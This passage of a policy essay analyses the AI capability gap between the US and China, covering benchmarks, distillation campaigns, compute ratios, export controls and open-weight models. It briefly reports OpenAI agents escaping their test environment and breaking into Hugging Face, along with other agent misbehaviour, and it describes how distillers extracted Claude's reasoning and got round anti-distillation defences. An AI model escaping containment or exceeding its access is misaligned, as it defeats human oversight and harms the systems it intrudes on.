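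The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reached similar figures for cyber ability using 70 tests of its own. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) reports in his newsletter, *Import AI 465*, that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 a month after GLM-5.2, and Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the next day. Kimi K3 had ranked above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (writing the parts of a website that users see) on Arena, which compares models mostly by asking people which of two answers they prefer. It also came third on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score. According to *Have Chinese AI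 Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the blogger scaling01 (2026), Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published, and Fable 5 on 12.

A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave a less favorable picture of one field. The two institutes asked models to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest American models completed it six and seven times. In a separate test on 41 weaknesses in the software behind the Chrome browser, the best American models gained full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. The institutes stress that these results are preliminary,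 and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability rests on the browser test alone.

By the middle of September, Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis's index, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released stronger models. Each Chinese release narrows the gap, which then grows until the next one, so a newspaper that measures the gap on launch day finds it near its smallest.

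Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August with better coding skills, and DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The state-owned newspaper China Daily reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the phone maker Xiaomi had two of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in the month to early October. By late November, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index.

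### Where "6 per cent" and "3 per cent" come from

In July 2026 The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported that Chinese models trailed American ones in performance by 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May, after a year in which the gap averaged 10 to 15 per cent. In October China Daily put the gap at about 3 per cent following the release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Both got their figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company Bloomberg, so these are successive readings of a single measure and do not confirm one another. The Next Web mentions the rankings of LiveBench, a public collection of tests, but does not give the formula for the gap. China Daily notes that Artificial Analysis rated some other Chinese models above DeepSeek, so it is odd that a DeepSeek model brought the gap to a record low.

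Even if Bloomberg Intelligence's arithmetic is correct, a small percentage gap in scores can be a long gap in time. In November 2025 Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.05 on Epoch AI's index, less than 6 per cent behind the 153.99 scored by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out 12 days later. But OpenAI's o4-mini had scored 144.92 in April, so Kimi K2 Thinking had only just matched what an American model had achieved nearly seven months earlier. By the same arithmetic the original GPT-4, at 125.76, was only 18 per cent behind Gemini 3 Pro, despite being 32 months older. Percentages of such a scale mean very little because its zero point is arbitrary.

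Percentages of questions answered correctly have a different weakness, which is that the same difference in ability looks smaller on easier tests. CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, a difference that multiplies the odds by about 14. By this formula, if DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93 per cent of the time, a difference of 43 percentage points. If DeepSeek's model solves an easier task 95 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99.6 per cent of the time, a difference of fewer than five points. A collection of mostly easy tests will therefore show China close behind, and old tests become easy as models improve.

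Cloutier, Kan and colleagues make the same point about history when they warn against judging all past models by a single set of tests, because every test reflects the period in which it was designed. Index makers respond by replacing tests that have become too easy, but scores from before and after a change are then no longer comparable.

### What the tests leave out

Nearly all of these comparisons use models that the public can buy or download. CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 explicitly compared publicly released models. American developers sometimes finish a model months before they sell it widely, or sell it only to chosen customers, so the lead inside their laboratories can be longer than the public one. For example, when CAISI added Anthropic's Mythos Preview to the GLM-5.2 comparison, it scored 57 per cent on the Chrome test, against 38 for Opus 4.8 and 21 for GLM-5.2. Comparing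 GLM-5.2 only with Opus 4.8 would have missed much of the gap. Chinese companies or government laboratories may have unreleased models too. The private lead matters most for the worse-hands argument, because an actor can use a model for repression or war without ever selling it, but it is also the lead outsiders know least about.

Developers can also train for the tests. Test questions and answers published online end up in training data, and a company can practise on material very similar to a well-known test. This problem is not limited to Chinese developers. SPAR (2026), a research programme that checked 194 published scores against independent results, found that companies' own figures were 5 percentage points too high on average, with no significant difference between the two countries. It also found that the gap between the countries varied almost fivefold depending on the measure used.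 Private tests such as PortBench give a fairer comparison, although outsiders cannot inspect them and CAISI has an interest in the result.

A single figure for the gap hides differences between skills. DeepSeek V4 was nearly level with the best models in mathematics but far behind in abstract puzzles. GLM-5.2's gap with the American models was about two months smaller in cyber skills than overall. Kimi K3 seems to have been weaker in cyber skills than overall, since it ranked third in the world on a general index but performed far below the best at breaking into computers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects this weakness with an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that Moonshot had distilled an Anthropic model. Distillation could explain the weakness, because a model that learns from another's answers learns less about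 subjects on which the other refuses to help, but the weakness does not prove the accusation. The cyber gap is the relevant measure for concerns about criminals, while concerns about economic or military dominance need a wider set of measures, which may give a different number.

### Is the gap widening?

The figures below show how old an American model was when a Chinese one matched it. Each of the three Chinese models rated on Epoch AI's general index is compared with the most recent American leader it overtook.

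| Chinese model | Released | Measured by | American model it matched | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Epoch AI | o1-mini, September 2024 | 4 |
| Qwen3 Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | Epoch AI | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Epoch AI | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 |
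| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | CAISI | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 |

Chinese developers made no measurable progress on Epoch AI's index between July and December 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking scored 145.3 in July, and the leading Chinese releases of September, November and December all scored between 144.6 and 145.3, differences well within the margin of error. Over the same period the top American score rose from 147.4, for xAI's Grok 4 in July, to almost 154. CAISI concluded in November that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model yet but still behind the leading American ones. The gap then narrowed in early summer 2026. Epoch AI's figures support quite different estimates of the lag. It says the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been four months behind on average since January 2026. It also gives an average difference of 8 points, which is about seven months of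 progress at the 14 points a year by which the frontier has risen since September 2024.

*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, late November 2026) reported that the gap might grow to nine months. The article starts from Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September. It argues that new American rules on renting out chips and better defences against distillation would slow Chinese companies. Z.ai had reportedly postponed releases because it could not get enough chips. The nine-month figure is a projection that assumes the defences against distillation work, and the article gives no source for it.

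Tom's Hardware also says, citing an Epoch AI report, that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "in intelligence". This appears to be a misreading of Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which measured only cyber ability.

Artificial Analysis's index is better evidence of a recent widening. In July only two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, ranked above Kimi K3. In late November Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47 points against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and four American companies had models above it. But Artificial Analysis had changed its tests shortly before, and Tom's Hardware says that Chinese models fell "slightly further behind" on the new ones, which include a measure of how often a model makes things up. Part of the widening comes from the new tests and part from the stronger American models released that autumn. Separating the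 two would require the same models' scores on both versions of the index. The word "slightly" suggests that the new tests account for the smaller part, but it is a journalist's description, not a calculation. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 28 per cent behind the leader on this index, weeks after the press had reported a record-low gap of 3 per cent on Bloomberg Intelligence's measure.

At about the same time, 80,000 Hours put the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests. It also cites researchers who think China's chip shortage alone would put it about 13 months behind. So the best current evidence is that the gap widened somewhat in autumn 2026, from a low in the summer to near its average since 2023.

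### Premise 2 compared with 2023

Chinese developers are much closer than Toner, Xiao and Ding believed. The widest gap in Epoch AI's record is 14 months, well short of two years. Microsoft's Brad Smith claimed that the gap was a matter of months, and his claim has held up better than theirs. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, quoted by China Daily, agrees with the three researchers that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek, but says it is now only two to three months behind. No general test in the table supports a gap that small.

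The number of Chinese competitors has also grown. Since the start of 2025, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai have all had a claim to the best Chinese model. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, a commentary in Fortune, counts dozens of firms with competitive models, including the food-delivery company Meituan, which suggests the skills have spread widely. If one firm runs out of money or chips, another can take its place, so premise 2 no longer depends on a single company.

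Premise 2 is therefore stronger for China than it was in 2023, though weaker than the headlines of July 2026 implied. A rival that is six or seven months behind will not get there first unless the leaders stumble, slow down or lose their model to theft. The lag has not been shrinking steadily, since in late 2026 it was about the same as its average since 2023. An American company's closest competitors are still the other American companies. On Artificial Analysis's index in late November, models from OpenAI, Google and Meta all ranked between Anthropic's best model and the best Chinese model.

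The lead is also much shorter than people who want to use it had hoped. Aschenbrenner's plan to pause for six months assumed a lead of two years, and Anthropic's favourable scenario has democracies 12 to 24 months ahead. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks fear of China persists whatever the tests show, because people turn to its electricity, data or talent whenever its models prove to be behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, does offer a measurable limit. In the essay that Qian quotes, he writes that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over authoritarian states. That rule allows a substantial slowdown if the lead is seven months, but very little if Zhang is right that it is two or three.

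## Whether a slowdown would lose the lead

Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. On that assumption, Chinese companies would catch up if American ones stopped for seven months. But Chinese developers train on the answers of American models and do much of their work on American chips, so an American slowdown might slow them too. How long the United States could slow down without losing its lead depends largely on how strong that effect is.

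### People, methods and chips

Chinese developers do not lack talent. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and a growing number stay there to work. Their work has made models cheaper to run. But ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology that analysed the slowdown question in late 2026, doubts that efficiency explains how close Chinese developers are to American ones. Researchers need chips to test ideas, so companies with more chips should find more improvements. American companies can also adopt the best Chinese methods.

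Followers have other cheap ways to keep up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists gossip between researchers, staff who change employers, and reconstructing a method from public information. Just knowing that something is possible also helps. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

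Chips are China's main weakness. 80,000 Hours estimates that the US produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. China cannot buy the machines that make the most advanced chips, and it struggles to make the fast memory they need. Even so, American chips will provide about two thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. Some arrive legally. In January 2026 the US approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, but Beijing told its companies to hold off to protect China's own chip industry. Chinese companies instead bought more than a million gaming and design cards that fall just under the export limits. Smugglers supply others. One network relabelled Nvidia chips with an invented brand and moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth.

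Renting is the main way Chinese companies get access to Nvidia's best chips. US rules stopped Nvidia from selling the chips to these companies, but they could still use them in data centres abroad. Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle, ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway, and most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with the model.

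The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data it took illicitly from American laboratories (CFR, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*). The Chinese embassy called the accusations "entirely unfounded" (Heffernan 2026, *United States vs China*).

### The distillation campaigns

Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations of distillation. In February 2026, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* breaks these figures down by company. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had run a larger campaign, which Constantin (2026) describes in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest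 distillation campaign against Claude*. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) raised the figures again and accused seven Chinese developers in all.

| Published | Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million, April to June |
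| September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million, May to July |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | Over 23 million, May to July |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |

The two Alibaba figures overlap in time, so adding them together could double-count. Alibaba mainly wanted Claude's reasoning. It added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its intermediate steps, and trained its Qwen models on the results. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days and kept at least some of the answers for training.

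Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and is lobbying for laws against distillation, so its accusations alone are not conclusive, but they have some official support. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that on 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cyber security agency CISA named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024. Moonshot replied to the White House that Kimi K3 was released only 37 days after Anthropic's Fable 5, which is too little time to train a leading model, according to ignacyr's blog post *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that it copied Fable 5, but it doesn't address the older Claude models, which Anthropic says Moonshot was querying in May.

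Even accurate counts would not show how much the copying helped. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judged the impact of the February campaigns "very mixed", because developers use much of this output for routine cleaning of their own data. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that training on a stronger model's output is an efficient way to get a model to start reasoning, but strongly disputes that Chinese progress would stop or slow substantially without it.

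Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, can greatly improve a weak model. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. This result probably overstates what Alibaba or Moonshot could gain from Claude, because models already close to the frontier have much less to gain from a stronger model.

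American companies have since made copying harder. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning, try to detect attempts to extract it, and check any reasoning that users send back to them. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses because it suspects distillation. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90 to 99 per cent less data, and the measures may cost it 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. In OpenAI's tests, people's success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent.

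Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around these defences. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in which resellers offer access to Claude through foreign addresses, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. The hidden reasoning matters less in programming because customers can see the code and the steps an AI takes to write it. A Chinese developer can test that code and train on whatever works.

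### Turning chips into months

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has estimated how much distillation narrows the American lead. According to ChinaTalk, the calculation starts from the finding that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. IFP used past scores on Epoch AI's index to estimate how capability rises with compute, and concluded that this advantage should give a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated, partly from DeepSeek's distillation experiments, that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the lead that Epoch AI measures.

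If each doubling of compute is worth the same number of months, 16 times as much compute is worth four doublings of 3.25 months each. Distillation then helps Chinese developers as much as two doublings would, which 80,000 Hours describes as having four times as many chips. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington reaches a similar result, estimating that the gap could almost double without distillation.

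The estimate is weakest where it converts a chip advantage into months of lead. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that different assumptions could change some estimates of efficiency gains by close to a factor of ten. As a rough check, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model falls 16-fold a year by one method and 60-fold by another. At those rates, a developer with a sixteenth of the compute could match a leading model after 12 or 8 months. A lead of 13 months is therefore plausible but on the high side, although MIRI's rates may already include some gains from copying.

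IFP also attributes the whole reduction in the gap, from 13 months to about 6.5, to distillation, but other kinds of imitation may account for some of it. ChinaTalk calls all of these methods, including distillation, "drafting", the same cycling metaphor that Toner, Xiao and Ding used in 2023. A laboratory a few months behind can buy, at a fraction of the price, the specialised training data and practice tasks that the leaders used. It can also adopt methods that the leaders have already shown to work, and it may steal others. ChinaTalk therefore thinks that China gains somewhat more than 6.5 months from following America.

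The ratio of 16 to 1 is itself open to question, because other writers give very different figures.

| Compute ratio | What it compares | Lead at 3.25 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | Top American developers and Chinese developers (IFP) | 13 months |
| 11 to 1 | The US and China's AI sector, if Washington tightens its restrictions (a study that Anthropic cites) | 11 months |
| 9 to 1 | All American and all Chinese AI compute (Forethought) | 10 months |
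| 3.5 to 1 | One leading American developer and a Chinese counterpart (Forethought) | 6 months |

The figures from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, come from Parrack (2026), *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*. The ratios of 9 and 11 are compatible, since both compare whole countries and the higher one assumes stricter controls than today's. Spending also favours the US. Heffernan quotes a Goldman Sachs projection of $764 billion in 2026 for the five largest American data centre companies and $102 billion for their main Chinese counterparts, or about 7.5 to 1. The figure of 16 could also be right if the top American developers hold an unusually large share of their country's chips, or if many Chinese chips belong to companies that do not build frontier models.

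The ratio of 3.5 is much harder to reconcile with 16. If the leading American developers together had 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, a typical American developer would have about 16 times as much as a typical Chinese one, unless America had several times as many leading developers. The two estimates probably count different companies or different uses of chips. The choice matters because a ratio of 3.5 would produce a lead of about six months without any distillation. Beren's scepticism would then be justified, and China would have much less to lose from an American slowdown.

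### How long the leaders could slow

Let *G* be the lead in months, and *m* the margin that the leaders want to keep. Let *r* be the share of each month of progress the leaders give up that the rival loses too, because it has less to learn from. If the leaders give up *S* months of progress, the rival gives up *rS*, so the lead shrinks by *S*(1 − *r*). The leaders keep their margin as long as

*G* − *S*(1 − *r*) ≥ *m*, which means *S* ≤ (*G* − *m*)/(1 − *r*).

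With a seven-month lead and a three-month margin, the leaders can give up four months of progress if the rival is unaffected, or eight months if the rival loses half as much as they do. They would lose four months of progress by halting for four months or by working at half speed for eight. Amodei's rule is the special case in which the margin (*m*) and the rival's loss as a fraction of the leaders' loss (*r*) are both zero.

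| Lead | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.25 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 months | 4 | 5.3 | 8 |
| 9 months | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| 13 months | 10 | 13.3 | 20 |

Every row keeps a three-month margin. The nine-month row adds the two months ChinaTalk allows for models that American companies have finished but not yet released.

Nobody has measured *r*, but IFP's figures suggest an upper limit. If the leaders stopped completely, a Chinese developer that copied nothing would reach their level 13 months after they did. A developer that is 6.5 months behind and keeps copying would get there in between 6.5 and 13 months, slowing as it ran out of new things to copy. If it took the full 13, it would be moving at half its normal speed, so *r* = 0.5. On IFP's numbers, then, eight months is the most optimistic answer for a lead of seven, and the true figure probably lies between four and eight.

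Combining a lead of 13 months with *r* = 0.5 would also be a mistake. The lead reaches 13 months only if American companies stop Chinese developers from copying, and developers who no longer copy would no longer slow down when the American companies do. Effective defences would therefore allow a slowdown of about ten months, and only after Chinese developers had fallen 13 months behind.

The formula also assumes that all the leading American companies slow down together, since one that slowed alone would fall behind the others long before Chinese companies caught up. Its *G* measures the time since the leaders had the ability that the rival has now. Whether a slowdown would lose the lead depends instead on how long the rival needs to reach the leaders' current level, which scaling01 calls the forward-looking gap and considers more uncertain because it depends on the rival's future chips and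 talent.

### Limits on research and delays in release

ChinaTalk applies this reasoning to two kinds of policy. One would cap the compute American companies use for research or restrict their use of AI to automate it. Because each further step in capability takes several times more compute, a large cut in compute would cause a relatively short delay. By IFP's conversion, American developers that halved their research compute would eventually lose about three months. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would shorten the lead but probably not eliminate it.

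The other policy would let companies keep building but require them to test each new model for longer before releasing it. ChinaTalk does not count this as a slowdown, because the leaders' abilities would keep growing. Suppose Chinese developers gain about six months of progress by following America, and American companies hold their models back for an extra six months. Chinese developers would then lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the real gap might stay the same or even widen. The public gap would look smaller, because the best American models would be unreleased.

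Delaying a model's release protects customers and the public from a dangerous product, but it protects less against loss of control, because a model can do harm before it is released. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A longer wait before release would not have prevented this. Limits on research would at least give people more time before the next, stronger model arrived.

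Parrack assumes the safety case for slowing is sound and asks whether American security could withstand a slowdown. By a slowdown he means running research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping its compute, while continuing to sell and use AI. He thinks the harm to security may be close to zero, since racing causes setbacks of its own. Training pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks or months in 2026, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A slower pace would also give companies time to protect their model weights and research secrets from foreign spies, whose thefts could end the lead overnight. But companies have also lost time to accidents that a slower pace might not prevent, so the argument about setbacks rests more on plausibility than on evidence.

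His main argument is that the real American advantage is a lead of several years in compute, which a slowdown in research would not use up. He estimates that 3.5 times as much compute lets a laboratory do research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root, because experiments cannot all run at once. American companies could therefore match the speed of Chinese research with a fraction of their chips and use the rest for safety and security. Alternatively, they could put, say, twice as much compute into research as China does and extend their lead.

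The US would also have far more chips than China for running AI. If China put half its compute into research and one American company matched that amount, the US would have about 17 times as much compute as China left for running AI in the economy and the armed forces. If three American companies each matched it, the US would still have 15 times as much left.

### Pooled chips and compounding leads

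Beijing could answer an American slowdown by giving all its chips to one project, which Washington would find hard to copy. If America had nine times China's AI compute, an American company would need a ninth of its country's total to equal all of China's. A company with a fifth would have 1.8 times the Chinese total, an advantage equivalent to less than three months on IFP's conversion. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* still expects the American lead in compute to hold even if China centralises nearly all its compute by 2027 and America centralises hardly any. Pooling would also leave Chinese companies with fewer chips to serve their customers, who already face shortages. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that Moonshot admitted soon after launching Kimi K2 in 2025 that the model was very slow.

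The prospect of AI doing AI research makes this question harder. In *2028*, Anthropic argues that more chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and that this process will speed up as models help to build their successors. A leader that slowed down just before this acceleration began would give up the period in which its advantage was about to grow fastest. If the rival reached that point first, the leader might never regain the lead.

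This is a good reason to want a larger margin *m* as automated research approaches, but a weaker reason to refuse any slowdown, because a loop that runs on compute favours the side with more of it. As long as the rival has only a fraction of the leader's chips, the leader can resume at a higher speed after a slowdown. This reasoning fails if the rival steals the leader's best research model, or if the loop depends more on ideas than on chips. Anthropic's account of why compute matters counts against the second possibility.

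Distillation complicates matters because it works best for programming, the skill that automated research needs most. MiniMax, which accounted for most of the exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February, concentrated on programming by AI agents. ChinaTalk thinks this is the area where Chinese developers have copied most and are closest to the American frontier. AI research is mostly software work, so a rival that copies programming ability could use it to start its own loop of automated research. The rival would still have to run that loop on fewer chips, which limits the benefit.

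### Export controls in late 2026

All these calculations assume that China remains short of chips, but American export controls have a mixed record. *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, a commentary by the RAND researcher Heim, describes several failures. Specification errors in the 2022 rules let Nvidia sell slightly modified chips, which DeepSeek then used. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about three million chip components for Huawei through another Chinese company. These were enough to equal about a million of Nvidia's banned H100 chips, far more than any estimate of the number smuggled. In 2025 the White House restricted sales of another Nvidia chip, the H20, and then allowed them again.

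Enforcement seems to work when governments try it. The United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, and Malaysia began to require export permits. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 per cent.

In autumn 2026 a scandal pushed Washington to act on the renting of computing power to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted an affair with a woman whom US intelligence reportedly believes to be a Chinese spy. According to 80,000 Hours, The New York Times reported that officials think China recruited her to gather information and perhaps to press for sales of Nvidia's best chips to China. Tom's Hardware links the affair to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power, and says the Commerce Department afterwards tightened the rules on rentals to Chinese customers. Data centres in the region now have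 spare capacity, which suggests the new rules had an effect. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, but only about 16 per cent of Huawei's AI chips this year used Chinese-made memory.

Whether the controls last depends on politics. Huang has argued for selling more chips to China so that its developers keep using American technology. David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, said that "every month counts" in the race with China, but also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. 80,000 Hours rightly finds this hard to reconcile with the race argument. Anyone who thinks America cannot spare a month for safety has an even stronger reason not to sell China chips that would shorten the lead.

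### Electricity, data and the supply of researchers

China's other strengths do not change these estimates much. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, compared with 54 in the US, according to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*. Qian argues that cheap power helps China run less efficient chips but cannot replace the advanced ones it lacks. Industry also uses almost two thirds of China's electricity. China's power supply would become a serious advantage if it could make good chips in large numbers, but developing that capacity would take longer than the few months of slowdown under discussion.

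Chinese and American developers train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet, despite China's state surveillance and huge online population. Chinese accounts for only about 1.1 per cent of web content, and Chinese companies have little reason to share the data they collect. More of the recent progress has come from later training on specialised tasks, which used about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 and is projected to use 55 per cent in late 2026. Qian considers China's industry for supplying data for this training much less developed than America's.

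America has kept most of its Chinese-born AI researchers but is attracting far fewer researchers from abroad. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, Qian reports. SAN, citing Stanford, says that the number of AI researchers and engineers moving to the US has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. That decline could hurt America badly over ten years but would hardly matter over ten months.

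### What racing gives the rival

If Chinese developers depend on American progress, faster American progress helps them too. *The Imitation Trap*, an article in the newsletter AI Under Heaven, reports an informed source's view that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if ChatGPT had not launched in 2022. This is one anonymous opinion, but it fits the pattern of Chinese equivalents appearing about four to six months after each major American release.

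Anthropic's September disclosures contain more direct evidence. Alibaba used Claude to train its models, develop its internal infrastructure, build training environments and research new model designs. Engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau thought they were using DeepSeek, but DeepSeek was passing their requests to Claude. So an American model was helping with the kind of state surveillance that Anthropic cites as a reason to stay ahead of China.

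An American slowdown does less to help China take the lead if Chinese developers slow down as well, which weakens the case for full speed. The think tank CNAS (2026) adds that once one Chinese company has extracted an ability from an American model, others can distil it from that company's model, so even brief access to the American model can help the whole Chinese industry.

Selling a model lets rivals distill it by training their own models on its outputs. A company that kept building at full speed but sold nothing would, in principle, give its rivals little to copy. In practice, companies pay for their chips partly with revenue from customers, and each new public model gives rivals something new to copy. One company couldn't stop the copying alone, because Chinese developers would turn to whichever American models remained on sale. Distillation is therefore a stronger argument for a joint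 slowdown than for any one developer to withdraw.

Some Chinese executives also think copying will keep their companies behind. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling any outside models, reportedly in part to avoid angering the White House and in part because copying Claude could narrow the gap but would hardly ever let ByteDance overtake. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it learned to do original work. If other Chinese companies stop distilling, by choice or because American defences prevent it, they will probably fall further behind at first. But they would depend less on American progress, so a later American slowdown would slow them less.

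## Open-weight models and whether anything can be kept from anyone

Publishing a model's weights gives its full ability to rivals, researchers and criminals, whereas distillation copies only part of it. If the main worry is criminals, the best downloadable model therefore matters more than the best Chinese one. The sooner downloadable models match the leading developers' best, the less harm those developers can prevent by getting there first.

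### How open weights spread

Meta's Llama models were the leading open-weight models in 2023, but they were far behind the best closed models. Meta took more than a year to match OpenAI's GPT-4 with Llama-3-405B on a test called WeirdML, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* DeepSeek's R1 was only about four months behind the closed model it matched.

Since R1, Chinese companies have published many of the strongest open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM and Xiaomi's MiMo. Among American companies, OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025, and Meta released Muse Glimmer a year later. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that more than 50 companies have signed a letter calling open weights essential to American leadership.

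Figures on the use of open-weight models are incomplete because nobody can count the copies people run on their own machines, and marketplaces such as OpenRouter, where Xiaomi's models are popular, record only some of the traffic. Low prices are part of these models' appeal. The British AI Security Institute estimated that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

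Chinese developers have become more guarded with their best models. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and said it would release the weights at the end of the month. When Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 in August, it first gave access only to selected security partners, then published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models. Moonshot and Z.ai delayed by only a few weeks, but revenue from selling access and fear of misuse both give developers reason to wait longer next time.

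### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by three months on average, or about 7 points on its general index, roughly the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In May 2026 it estimated four months and 8 points. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a blog post, applied the same method to Artificial Analysis's index and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model 3.4 months older. All three lags measure how old a closed model is when an open one matches it. The gap to the best closed model can be larger, since GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index when Anthropic's Fable 5 already scored 60.

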